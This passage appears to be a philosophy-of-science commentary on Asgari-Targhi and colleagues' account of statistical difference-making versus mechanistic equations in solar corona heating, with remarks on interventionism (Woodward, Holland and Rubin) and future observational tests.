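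Asgari-Targhi and colleagues associate the statistical study with difference-making, the idea that changing a cause would change its effect, and the equations with mechanism, the process that connects cause and effect. They don't rank one above the other, but think scientists rely too heavily on statistics. They also criticise interventionism for denying that a variable can be a cause if nobody could manipulate it even in principle. That criticism applies better to Holland and Rubin than to Woodward, who counts the moon as a cause of the tides even if no physical process could change its pull without also affecting the tides in another way.

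The division between the two methods also seems too sharp. Once physicists have the equations, they can change the strength of the magnetic field in the model and calculate how the heating changes, which is what an interventionist wants to know. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues themselves note that equations for predators and prey support predictions of this kind. The equations both describe a mechanism and show what would make a difference, as the helium calculation does.

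Physicists can keep observing the corona as it changes, which they can't do with the early universe. The wave models predict variations that current instruments can't detect, and future NASA instruments with sharper resolution may show whether those variations occur.
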